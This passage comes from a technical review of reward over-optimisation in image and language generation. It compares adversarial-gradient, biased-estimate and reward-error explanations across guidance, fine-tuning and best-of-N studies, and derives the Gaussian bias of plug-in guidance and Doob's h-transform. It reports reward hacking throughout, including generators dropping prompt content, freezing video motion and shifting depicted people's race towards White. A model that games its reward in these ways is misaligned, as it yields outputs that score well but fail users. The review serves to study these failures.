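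In their main comparison, Zhai and colleagues used DNO and MIRA to optimise the Aesthetic Score for 50 iterations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, with 45 simple animal prompts. They measured how far each method's pictures had drifted from 900 ordinary samples using CMMD, a distance between image distributions. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures in 80.30% of comparisons.

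This is good evidence of exploitation at inference time, because DNO's pictures had higher average rewards than MIRA's but people liked them less. It is weaker evidence of an adversarial cause. A larger penalty lowered MIRA's average reward further, so people may have preferred MIRA because it optimised less. The margin was also much smaller on SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward, where people preferred MIRA to DNO in only 55.75% of comparisons.

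Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced a picture with a high Aesthetic Score and no fly. The Aesthetic Score does not take the prompt as an input. If the picture is beautiful, its high score is correct, and the failure comes from the developer's choice of a reward that ignores part of what the user wanted.

Zhai and colleagues' simplest rewards show this most clearly. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. Darkness is computed from pixel values by a formula that is correct for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. Optimising it still removed content, just as optimising a learned reward did. Optimising JPEG file size, which is not differentiable because compression rounds numbers, similarly made DNO's pictures nearly blank.

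Guidance itself shows the same pattern. In examples from Dandapanthula and Boffi, the baseline guidance method turned a scene into a flat blue image when the reward was blueness, and the artist and candles in the prompt disappeared. With ImageReward, it brightened the lamps of a market and washed out everything else, and it produced a single dramatic picture of a miner when the prompt asked for a diorama split into parts. In a third ImageReward example, an archaeologist lacked the requested brush, but this is weaker evidence because the unguided model could also omit it.

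These are a few selected pictures, but they come from the setting most relevant here, in which the gradient of a learned preference reward guides a frozen diffusion model during sampling. The visible failures are lost objects, ignored instructions and poor lighting. None looks like the fine noise that Ye and colleagues found with DNO.

### Flattening the reward's gradient

Kim and Sim argue most explicitly that reward exploitation is an adversarial attack. They fine-tune diffusion models by backpropagating a reward into the weights, so their experiments do not test guidance. They do test whether smoothing the reward reduces exploitation, a question the noise-optimisation studies do not answer.

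They define the sharpness of a reward model as the average fall in reward after the worst small change to a picture:

S₁ = E[ r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε) ]

For a small radius ρ, this is approximately ρ times the average length of the reward's gradient. A reward is therefore sharp if a tiny, well-chosen change to the picture can alter it greatly.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. During training, they tracked sharpness, which reflects how sensitive HPSv2 is around the generated images, and the scores from two reward models not used in training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so these held-out scores tended to fall as the images moved into regions where HPSv2 was more sensitive.

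Adversarial exploitation would produce this correlation, but other processes could too. The measurements come from checkpoints during training, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same run will correlate strongly. Sharpness might also rise because the pictures have become unusual for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

Kim and Sim's remedy supplies an intervention. They replace the reward by its lowest value nearby, which for small ρ is roughly

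r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖.

The generator now gains less from a picture whose high reward depends on a steep local slope. In practice, the technique takes one step of length ρ down the reward's gradient and uses the gradient at the new point. It also applies the same idea to the diffusion model's weights, computing each update after a small change to the weights that lowers the reward. The table gives results on the HPSv2 test prompts for two fine-tuning methods, which differ in how many sampling steps they backpropagate through.

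| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 (training target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with flattening | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |

Flattening improved the held-out scores while the training target rose even higher, so the improvement cannot come from optimising less. The main weakness of the evidence from MIRA is that it does not rule out this explanation.

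The same table counts against a purely adversarial explanation. AlignProp raised its target score by only 1.4 points without flattening, compared with 8.5 with it. A generator that had found an adversarial shortcut should have scored high on the target and poorly on held-out rewards, but this one scored low on everything. Flattening seems to have fixed training that was going badly. A third method, ReFL, raised PickScore from 20.55 to 21.96 without flattening.

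The ablations also make it hard to attribute the improvement to a change in how the reward responds to pixels. Flattening with respect to the picture alone gave AlignProp a PickScore of 21.22, while perturbing only the weights gave 21.43. Weight perturbation is a general technique for stabilising training. Guidance has no weights to perturb, so at most the flattening with respect to the picture would carry over.

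The best radius is ρ = 0.01. In a 512 by 512 pixel image with values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that Euclidean length changes a typical value by about 0.3% of one brightness level. If such a small step changes the gradient enough to matter, the gradient must fluctuate over tiny distances, like the ripples in Srinivas and Fleuret's construction. Those ripples are too shallow to explain a large undeserved rise in reward.

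Kim and Sim rely mainly on reward models for evaluation. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but they say this study was too small for firm conclusions. Their experiments support the view that the local gradient of HPSv2 is unreliable and that smoothing makes it more useful. This closely parallels robust classifier guidance, and many of the gains are modest in both cases.

### When the generator leaves the reward model's training data

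In another fine-tuning study, *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to the generated samples. They trained a latent reward model on preference pairs to rate noisy video latents without decoding them into frames. They then froze it and fine-tuned a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters against it. A second loss, called an anchor, kept training the generator to reproduce real videos.

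| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with clear motion, fell by more than half while the reward rose. Subject consistency improved because an object that hardly moves looks the same in every frame.

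Su and colleagues attribute the failure to "distributional escape". In a fixed-reward run, the reward model's features for generated videos formed a cluster almost completely separate from those for real videos, with only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated cluster lay beyond the high-reward end of the real videos, in a region where the reward model had no training data. This is more direct evidence than a strange-looking picture that optimisation moves videos outside the training data.

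Some of the reward model's error existed before any optimisation. At step 0, it already scored the generator's ordinary output higher than real video, with an average of 0.666 for generated latents and 0.551 for real ones.

The anchor determined what the exploit looked like. Without it, the reward approached 0.95 within about 20 updates, the videos blurred by step 15, and grid-like artifacts appeared by step 24. With the anchor, the videos stayed recognisable but lost their motion. The anchor seems to have blocked the crude exploit and left one that looks more realistic, and the denoiser's pull towards the data might have the same effect during guidance.

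The results vary more between runs than a single table shows. In a separate fixed-reward run, dynamic degree was almost unchanged at about 67 by step 500, but imaging quality had dropped to 60.0. In an anchored run of 2,500 updates, the reward hardly rose. A frozen reward apparently fails in different ways from run to run, so the fall from 68.06 to 27.78 is an example rather than the typical size of the effect.

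Su and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model on the generator's latest samples, but that alone did not prevent the collapse. In two runs without the further constraints of their full method, dynamic degree rose above 80 and then fell below 20. Missing training data cannot have been the whole problem, because the reward model in these runs kept being trained on the generator's new samples. Their reward model also took noisy latents as input, as it had in training, so the right kind of input did not protect it from exploitation during fine-tuning.

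The reward model has a close counterpart in offline reinforcement learning, which learns to choose actions from a fixed log of past behaviour. This counterpart is the value function, a network that predicts the return from taking an action in a given situation. In *SPAR*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that following the value function's gradient amounts to making adversarial examples for it. They prove that a straight line between two actions on a smooth manifold strays from it by at most κ/8 times the squared distance between them, where κ is the maximum curvature, whereas a gradient step generally strays in proportion to its length. On a circle of radius 1, averaging two actions 0.1 apart leaves the circle by at most about 0.00125, but a step of 0.1 straight outwards leaves it by 0.1. In a simulated task in which a robot hand turns a pen, they measured how far the chosen actions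 lay from logged ones, with 1 marking the edge of the data. The distance was 6.32 for a method that followed the value gradient and 0.98 for their own method, which averages sampled actions by value. The best task scores in their comparison were still close, at 74.1 and 76.2, so leaving the data did not by itself ruin performance. No diffusion sampler was pulling the actions back, so this is evidence about learned scores in general and not about guided samplers.

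### Sorting the artifacts

An artifact fits the adversarial account best if it adds nothing a person would recognise and appears only when something follows the reward's gradient. Training methods that never differentiate the reward are a useful control for the second condition. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned diffusion models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which generates pictures, scores them and makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. PPO uses the reward's value but not its gradient.

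The models exploited their rewards anyway. With human-preference rewards, they settled on recurring styles, colours and visual templates. With GenEval, an automatic check that a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, they produced the objects correctly but often left out the background. Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance in all their experiments, so guidance cannot explain the recurring colours. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar exploitation at comparable rewards.

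Noise in a generated picture can come from the sampler rather than an adversarial gradient. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys related training methods that compare the rewards of several pictures made for the same prompt. It describes work showing that a sampler with too much randomness leaves noise in its pictures, which reward models may mistake for texture detail. If they do, training favours the noise through the same error that an adversarial attack would exploit, although nobody computed a gradient with respect to the picture.

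| Artifact | Reported with | Seen without the gradient of a learned reward? | Fit with the adversarial account |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency noise | DNO on PickScore | Yes, when the sampler itself leaves noise | Good |
| Grid-like patterns | Video fine-tuning without an anchor | Not tested in that study | Good |
| Saturated colours | DNO on several rewards | Yes, with strong classifier-free guidance | Weak |
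| Recurring styles and colours | PPO on preference rewards | Yes | Weak |
| Missing backgrounds | PPO on GenEval | Yes | Poor |
| Lost objects or instructions | DNO on the Aesthetic Score, guidance on ImageReward | Yes, with darkness and blueness rewards | Poor |
| Near-static video | Video fine-tuning with an anchor | Not tested in that study | Weak |

An artifact that also appears without gradient guidance is not evidence that an adversarial gradient caused it. Such a gradient could still have contributed to a given picture. For example, it could produce saturated colours by exploiting a broad, smooth error in the reward model, and blurring would not reveal this.

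Gradients may still make exploitation worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier hypothesis that fine-tuning methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible to exploitation because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. It finds that reinforcement learning produces unrealistic, artifact-heavy pictures across a wide range of rewards. A fair test of the hypothesis would compare pictures from both kinds of training at the same reward score.

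### How far the third premise holds

There is reasonably good evidence that learned rewards can have gradients like those of non-robust classifiers. DNO found fine patterns that PickScore scored highly, flattening HPSv2 made its gradient more useful, and a video generator reached a region that its latent reward model scored highly but was not trained on. Each result has another possible explanation, but because they involve different reward models and methods, together they make it unlikely that reward models are free of this defect.

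The evidence that this defect causes most reward exploitation during guidance is much weaker. The clearest noise patterns appear in four pictures, which DNO made without adding a gradient to any sampling step. The results on flattening and distributional escape come from fine-tuning, so they bear on guidance only indirectly. In the guidance examples with ImageReward, the visible damage was to the scene's content, and rewards that are simple formulas cause similar damage.

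An experiment could settle much of this by guiding a frozen model with PickScore's gradient, running a gradient-free search on the same prompts until both sets of pictures had the same average reward, and then rescoring all the pictures after a slight blur. People and a reward model not built on CLIP would also rate the pictures. If the guided pictures lost more of their reward after blurring and people liked them less, the gradient would be the cause. If both sets did equally badly on these tests, the problem would be the kinds of ordinary pictures that the reward model scores highly.

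## Over-optimization that needs no adversarial input

Guidance can ruin pictures even when the reward is a simple formula, such as blueness, that has no adversarial examples. Dandapanthula and Boffi trace this to the plug-in estimate that samplers use for the guidance term. They prove their main results for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. Gaussian data fill every dimension, so no direction leads off the data, and a quadratic reward has a single peak and a smooth gradient. Plug-in guidance still over-optimises in this setting, even though there is no source of adversarial gradients.

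### A biased step in the Gaussian case

The plug-in guidance estimates hₜ by averaging exp(λ r) over k draws of the clean sample. When k = 1, the log of this estimate is λ times the reward of one draw. Over many small steps the randomness of the draws averages out, so the sampler follows the gradient of the average reward instead of that of log hₜ.

Take one-dimensional data with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward r(x) = −(x − a)², which peaks at a. Given xₜ, the possible clean samples have a Gaussian distribution with mean m, the posterior mean, and variance σₜ². The two quantities are then

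one draw: E[λ r(x₀) | xₜ] = −λ(m − a)² − λσₜ²

exact: log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ] = −λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λσₜ²) − ½ log(1 + 2λσₜ²)

Only m depends on xₜ, so the one-draw gradient is too large by a factor of 1 + 2λσₜ². The exact average gives most weight to the clean samples nearest the peak. If some samples are already close to the peak, moving m closer gains less than the one-draw gradient implies. Scoring the posterior mean, as DPS does, gives the same gradient in this example, and so the same bias.

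Theorem 2 of Dandapanthula and Boffi gives the distribution of the finished samples. In one dimension, with κ = λσ², it is Gaussian. Its mean has moved from μ towards a by the fraction

√(πκ) e^(−κ) erfi(√κ), where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ exp(u²) du,

and its variance is σ² e^(−2κ). Under the exact tilt, the mean moves by the fraction 2κ/(1 + 2κ) and the variance is σ²/(1 + 2κ). The theorem is about a deterministic sampler. For a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the same equations give a shift of 1 − e^(−2κ) and a variance of σ²(1 − e^(−4κ))/(4κ).

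| At λσ² = 1 | Fraction of the way to the peak | Variance, as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.67 | 0.333 |
| One-draw guidance, deterministic sampler | 1.08 | 0.135 |
| One-draw guidance, fresh noise at each step | 0.86 | 0.245 |

The deterministic sampler overshoots the peak. Fresh noise removes the overshoot, but the samples still move too far and vary too little.

For example, let μ = 0, σ² = 1, a = 2 and λ = 1. The average reward is −5 without guidance, −0.78 under the exact tilt and −0.16 with one-draw guidance on the deterministic sampler. Moving from the exact tilt to one-draw guidance adds 0.62 to the average reward but raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution from 1.1 to 2.9. The exact tilt maximises reward minus divergence at this λ, so the added divergence outweighs the added reward. The samples lose fidelity to the data, which meets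 Dandapanthula and Boffi's definition of reward hacking, even though the reward in this example is correct everywhere.

Lowering λ does not repair the bias. A constant λ small enough to give the tilt's variance of 0.333 still moves the mean 0.77 of the way. The fix that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose, reward damping, replaces λ at each step with

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λσₜ²).

This cancels the excess factor exactly when the data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. With λσ² = 1, the strength starts at a third of λ, when the sample is pure noise, and rises to λ as the noise vanishes. Damping requires no extra computation. The variance of real data is unknown and differs between directions, so the user tunes σ by hand.

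Drawing more clean samples also reduces the bias, but very slowly. By Theorem 3, the finished samples from k-draw guidance and from one-draw guidance can be paired so that no pair is further apart than a constant times √(log k). The constant does not depend on the dimension d, but the required correction grows with d. At λσ² = 1, the standard deviation in each coordinate has to grow from 0.37σ to 0.58σ, which moves a typical sample by about 0.21σ√d. The number of draws must therefore grow exponentially with d, which is in the thousands for images.

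The bias comes from the curvature of the reward. Takakura and colleagues note that for one-dimensional Gaussian data and the linear reward r(x) = x, the plug-in estimate has no bias. For a reward that curves upwards, such as r(x) = (x − a)², the factor becomes 1 − 2λσₜ², and plug-in guidance is too weak. Over-optimization from this cause should therefore occur mainly around peaks of the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi saw this with a two-peaked reward, where samples crowded too closely around both peaks and damping corrected part of the error.

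### Failure to choose between separate modes

Plug-in guidance can also optimise too little. Suppose the data form two well-separated modes of equal size, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive samples and −R for negative ones. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of its samples in the better mode, which is 99.3% when λR = 5. The reward is flat except for the jump at zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Plug-in guidance with any finite number of draws therefore has no effect and leaves half the samples in the worse mode. Selecting the best of n samples gives one in the better mode with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 99.6% for n = 8.

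A step reward is an extreme case. With a smooth reward centred in the positive half, plug-in guidance did shift samples towards the better mode. But even with a smooth reward, the clean samples drawn from xₜ nearly all lie in the mode that xₜ is already in once the noise is low enough. A distant mode then hardly affects the plug-in gradient, however high its reward, although the exact term still gives that mode exponentially large weight.

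Dandapanthula and Boffi tested this on points spread evenly over 18 squares of a checkerboard, with a reward that peaked near the middle. The exact tilt would have reduced the samples' total variance to 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one draw and 1.40 with eight because many samples stayed in low-reward squares. In images, a mode might be a composition that the initial noise largely determines. A sampler that cannot switch to a better composition can gain reward only by altering the one it has, which may encourage crude changes.

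### Damping on a text-to-image model

For their image tests, Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They made four images per condition and judged them by eye. When they guided with ImageReward and no damping, the images lost the details described earlier. With damping, the archaeologist held a brush, the market gained colour as well as light, and the picture of the miner kept its split layout.

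These pictures are weak evidence for the Gaussian explanation. Dandapanthula and Boffi rescaled every guidance gradient to length 1 for numerical stability. In the simplest Gaussian case, the bias affects only the gradient's length, so rescaling removes it. Their blueness reward is also linear in the pixel values, so plug-in guidance would have no bias if pixels were Gaussian, yet the guidance turned a scene flat blue. Real pictures are far from Gaussian and FLUX works on latents, so a similar bias may exist, but the theorems do not establish it.

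The schedules also differ in overall strength. At the noisy end of the run, the damping formula gives a strength of 18 for the archaeologist and 33 for the miner, compared with 100 without damping. Weaker guidance alone could explain those improvements, but not the market scene, where the damped strength started at about 67, above the undamped strength of 50.

One FLUX test with measurements used a vision-language model as the reward, asking it whether the picture clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". Over 20 pictures per method, the average probability of a yes was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with undamped guidance and 0.83 with damping. Undamped guidance failed in this test because it lowered the score whose gradient it followed, whereas over-optimisation would have raised that score, whether the cause was an adversarial gradient or a biased estimate. Choosing the best of 16 unguided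 pictures gave 0.90 and the best of 16 damped ones gave 0.91, so most of the gain came from selecting a good starting point.

### Rewards that are wrong about ordinary pictures

Sampling exactly from the reward-tilted distribution would remove the estimation bias, but the samples would still favour whatever the reward model scores too highly. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of realistic picture.

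| Kind | Share without guidance | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Garish | 1% | 2 | 0 |

The tilt multiplies these shares by 1, e^λ and e^(2λ) and rescales them to add up to 1. The average quality rises from 0.49 at λ = 0 to 0.78 at λ ≈ 2, because good pictures replace dull ones. It then falls to 0.25 at λ = 5, when most pictures are garish, even though the average reward rises throughout.

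Differentiating the average quality q under the tilt with respect to λ shows why:

d/dλ E[q] = Cov(q, r),

where the covariance is taken under the tilt at the current λ. More optimisation helps as long as quality and reward rise together among the pictures that the tilt currently favours. A reward model can agree well with people on typical pictures and still disagree with them at the top of its range. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same zero-covariance condition for the best setting of a selection method. They also state that quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. That requires a further condition, because a fourth, very rare kind of picture with a reward of 3 and a quality of 1 would make quality rise, fall and rise again.

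The size of the errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning huge errors are not rare enough, a generator can gain unlimited reward without becoming any more useful, even under a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets usefulness grow without limit. The language reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed. Small errors can still do harm when they depend on the content, as in the garish pictures.

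Real reward models make errors of this kind. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces, two of which were real photographs. People tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive above the other, even when told to judge only fidelity and quality. The bias was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

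The researchers then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, one at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences, CLIP and the Aesthetic Score, did not show this pattern.

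In one comparison, PickScore gave 20.52 to an attractive face with visible flaws from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and 20.03 to an unattractive face from the much newer GPT-Image-2. If a generator were equally likely to produce either picture, an exact tilt with λ = 5 would make the flawed face about 12 times as probable as the other. Mannering and colleagues also report that generators aligned with such rewards can override a prompt that explicitly asks for an unattractive face.

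A more accurate or more robust reward model would not remove this bias, because people share it and the model correctly predicts which picture they will choose. The result counts as exploitation only if the score was meant to measure the quality of the image rather than people's choices.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) link bias in reward models to the effects of optimising against them. They scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and the reward models HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the gradients of these two models to optimise the starting noise of fast image generators, with prompts that did not mention race. After optimisation with either model, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that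 had initially shown Black people as showing White people.

The optimisation moved the pictures towards features that already scored higher in matched pictures. There is no reason to expect an adversarial pattern to produce a recognisable person of a different race. However, the experiment followed a gradient, so it does not show that exact sampling would shift the pictures as much.

### Selection without gradients

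Best-of-N uses no gradient and, unlike gradient guidance, limits how much more probable an unusual output can become. An output can be selected only if it is among the N candidates, so selection makes it at most N times as probable as it is in a single sample. An adversarial pattern with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in a sample therefore remains practically impossible at N = 512.

Uehara and colleagues treat best-of-N as another approximation to the reward tilt. Khalaf and colleagues show how close the approximation is for a variant that converts rewards to percentiles and draws the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original generator is within 0.007 of that of the exact tilt with the same average reward. The exploitation seen with best-of-N is therefore a good guide to what an exact sampler would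 do at a similar strength.

The clearest measurements come from language models, which choose discrete tokens and which developers seldom steer with reward gradients. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated N answers per question, with N up to 512, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They kept the answer that a reward model scored highest and checked whether it was correct. The table's last column gives the accuracy at N = 512 when they subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from the reward.

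| Question set | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | With the penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

Adding candidates can't lower the highest reward, so a fall in accuracy means that selection is exploiting the reward model's errors. In one example question, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. A long answer in numbered steps used half of David's laundry instead and reached the wrong result, yet it scored higher than 99.8% of the answers. The reward model apparently gave higher scores for length and visible reasoning.

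Yu, Wu and Block attribute over-optimization to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, and the penalty is based on that error. At N = 512, selecting answers by the penalty alone reached 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard and 11.9% on MATH-500, better than combining it with the reward. Part of the effect may come from formatting, since the penalty favours answers in the required format, which the laundry answer also ignored.

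The errors thus come partly from unfamiliar input. But the language model produced every one of these answers by ordinary sampling, so no search was needed to push the text away from what the model normally writes. The garish pictures in the earlier example are similar. They make up only 1% of the output, so they hardly affect a test on typical samples, but the highest-scoring of 512 candidates is garish 99.4% of the time.

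*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, with a quarter of the training labels flipped, and treated the larger model's score as the true quality. In some runs, that score rose and then fell as N grew. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

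*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps (2025)* describes the same method for images, using best-of-N over a diffusion model's starting noises. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling (2025)*, which uses an autoregressive image generator instead, reports that search overfits to the biases of the scoring model.Utilizing an aesthetic score may produce images that ignore key details of the prompt, while using a text-matching score may reduce visual quality.

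### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts that the adversarial account does not | Relation to the adversarial account |
|---|---|---|
| Biased estimate of the guidance term | Samples move too far and lose variety even when the reward is correct everywhere | Adds to it, by strengthening the whole gradient |
| Reward wrong about ordinary samples | Unaltered pictures with the overrated feature already score too high, and selection favours them | Adds to it, and competes with it to explain realistic failures |

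Selecting high-reward outputs is a way to test these explanations rather than another cause of over-optimization. Like fine-tuning with PPO, it exploits the reward model without using that model's gradient, so reward exploitation is not always an adversarial attack.

The biased estimate and the adversarial gradient can easily act together, but their effects should be strongest at different times. If plug-in guidance is three times as strong as it should be at some step, it also triples the adversarial part of the gradient. The excess factor 1 + 2λσₜ² is largest at high noise, when many clean samples are still possible, and approaches 1 as the noise falls. Fine adversarial patterns should enter late, because the denoiser filters them out of the gradient until the noise is low. Weakening guidance only in the early steps should therefore restore variety but leave the fine patterns in place,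 while weakening it only in the late steps should remove the patterns without restoring variety.

An error about ordinary pictures should persist under both changes. Such an error is not fully distinct from an adversarial one, because some of the patterns that fool classifiers also occur faintly in real images. A reward model that overrates one of these patterns scores some ordinary pictures too highly, and its gradient also points towards an exaggerated version of the pattern that no ordinary picture contains. Best-of-N can find only the natural version, whereas guidance can keep strengthening the pattern as far as the denoiser allows.

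## What the exact conditional expectation does and does not fix

Naive and plug-in guidance both replace the h-function with something easier to compute, so some of their failures may come from the replacement. Suppose instead that a sampler had the exact function

hₜ(x) = E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ = x].

The gradient of the exact conditional expectation would not depend on the reward model's slopes in regions away from the data. The expectation would not correct wrong rewards for images the generator can make, and its guarantee no longer holds once the user multiplies the gradient by a guidance scale.

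### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Two simpler quantities resemble the h-function. The value, E[r(x₀) | xₜ], averages the reward instead of its exponential. Plug-in guidance with the posterior mean uses r(E[x₀ | xₜ]), the reward of the average clean sample. The logarithm of the h-function, divided by λ, is on the same scale as these two, and Kim calls it the soft value.

The two-point example from earlier separates all three. Its data points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are equally common, and its reward model

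r(x) = (1 + x₁)/2 − 3x₁(1 − x₁²) + 10x₂

correctly gives them 1 and 0. Let λ = 1 and ᾱₜ = 0.5, and let the noisy sample be xₜ = (0.39, 0). By Bayes' rule, the clean sample is then (1, 0) with a probability of 75%, and the posterior mean is (0.5, 0).

| Quantity | At xₜ = (0.39, 0) | Slope along the data line |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) ∣ xₜ] | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Value, E[r(x₀) ∣ xₜ] | 0.75 | 0.53 |
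| Reward of the posterior mean, r(E[x₀ ∣ xₜ]) | −0.38 | −0.27 |

The reward of the posterior mean is lower than the reward of either data point, and its slope has the wrong sign. The gradients of the value and the soft value have the same direction but different magnitudes. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the gradients of the three quantities differ in general.

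The gap between the value and the soft value grows with λ. At λ = 0.1 the soft value is 0.76, almost the plain average. At λ = 10 it is 0.97, close to the reward of the best sample still possible. For small λ, the soft value exceeds the value by about λ/2 times the variance of the reward given xₜ.

Some methods use the value deliberately. Takakura and colleagues guide with its gradient because, unlike the gradient of log hₜ, it can be estimated without bias from a few clean samples. They prove that this guidance raises the expected reward, but the resulting sampler does not generally target the reward-tilted distribution.

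### Doob's h-transform

The reward tilt makes each finished sample more or less probable in proportion to exp(λ r(x₀)). A sampler works step by step, so it needs to know how to change each step to get that result. Doob's h-transform gives the answer. If the unguided sampler moves from xₜ to a less noisy xₛ with probability density p(xₛ | xₜ), the transformed sampler uses

p(xₛ | xₜ) hₛ(xₛ) / hₜ(xₜ).

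These densities still integrate to 1, because hₜ(xₜ) is the average of hₛ(xₛ) over the next step. Over a whole run the factors multiply, and every intermediate h cancels. What remains is

h₀(x₀) / h_T(x_T) = exp(λ r(x₀)) / h_T(x_T).

So each run is weighted according to the reward of its finished sample, apart from a factor that depends on the starting noise. Drawing the starting noise with density proportional to p_T(x_T) h_T(x_T) removes that factor. When the steps are short, each one is a narrow Gaussian, and multiplying it by hₛ shifts its mean by the step's variance times ∇ log hₛ. Dhariwal and Nichol used the same shift for classifiers.

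Doob's original result covers conditioning a random process on an event, such as ending in a given set. *DEFT* (Denker, Didi and colleagues, 2024) extends it to noisy observations of the clean sample, and *Variance-Tilted Diffusion Models for Diverse Sampling* (2026) gives the formula for any non-negative weight on clean samples. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reward on clean samples determines the right guidance at every noise level. Earlier methods had chosen the guidance for noisy samples by hand.

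In practice samplers start from ordinary Gaussian noise and skip the correction to the starting distribution. This is usually harmless, because h_T is nearly constant if the noise has erased almost everything about the clean sample. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, bound the error for a yes/no constraint that a share h̄ of clean samples satisfy. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most

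√(I/2) / (2h̄),

where I is the information, in nats, that the starting noise retains about the clean sample. With I = 0.0001, the bound is 0.7% for a constraint that half the samples meet and 35% for one that 1% of them meet. It is only an upper bound, but rare targets leave less room for a careless start.

Dandapanthula and Boffi put the same condition on the sampler. The starting noise must be independent of the finished sample, which requires adding a specific amount of fresh noise at each step. In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the picture, so an average over the sampler's own continuations of xₜ would cover a single picture and leave nothing to reweight. A deterministic sampler can still use the h-function defined by noising clean samples. Jaiswal and Farooque point out that, with the corrected score and starting distribution, the deterministic sampler passes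 through the same distributions as the random one.

Small errors in the scores do not ruin the result. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds the final Kullback–Leibler divergence by the initial divergence plus one term per step. The score's contribution to each term is proportional to the step size times its mean squared error, so these errors add up rather than compound.

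If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no general method can compute the exact hₜ quickly for every distribution and reward. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a result by Gupta and others showing that, under this assumption, a diffusion model can sample some distributions quickly, but sampling from them to match a noisy linear measurement takes more than polynomial time, even approximately. These are worst cases, and photographs may be much easier.

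### The guidance term as a difference between two averages

Tweedie's formula, solved for the score, is

∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = ( √ᾱₜ E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ ) / (1 − ᾱₜ).

The formula holds for any distribution of clean samples, so it also holds for the reward tilt, with E*[x₀ | xₜ] denoting the posterior mean under the tilt:

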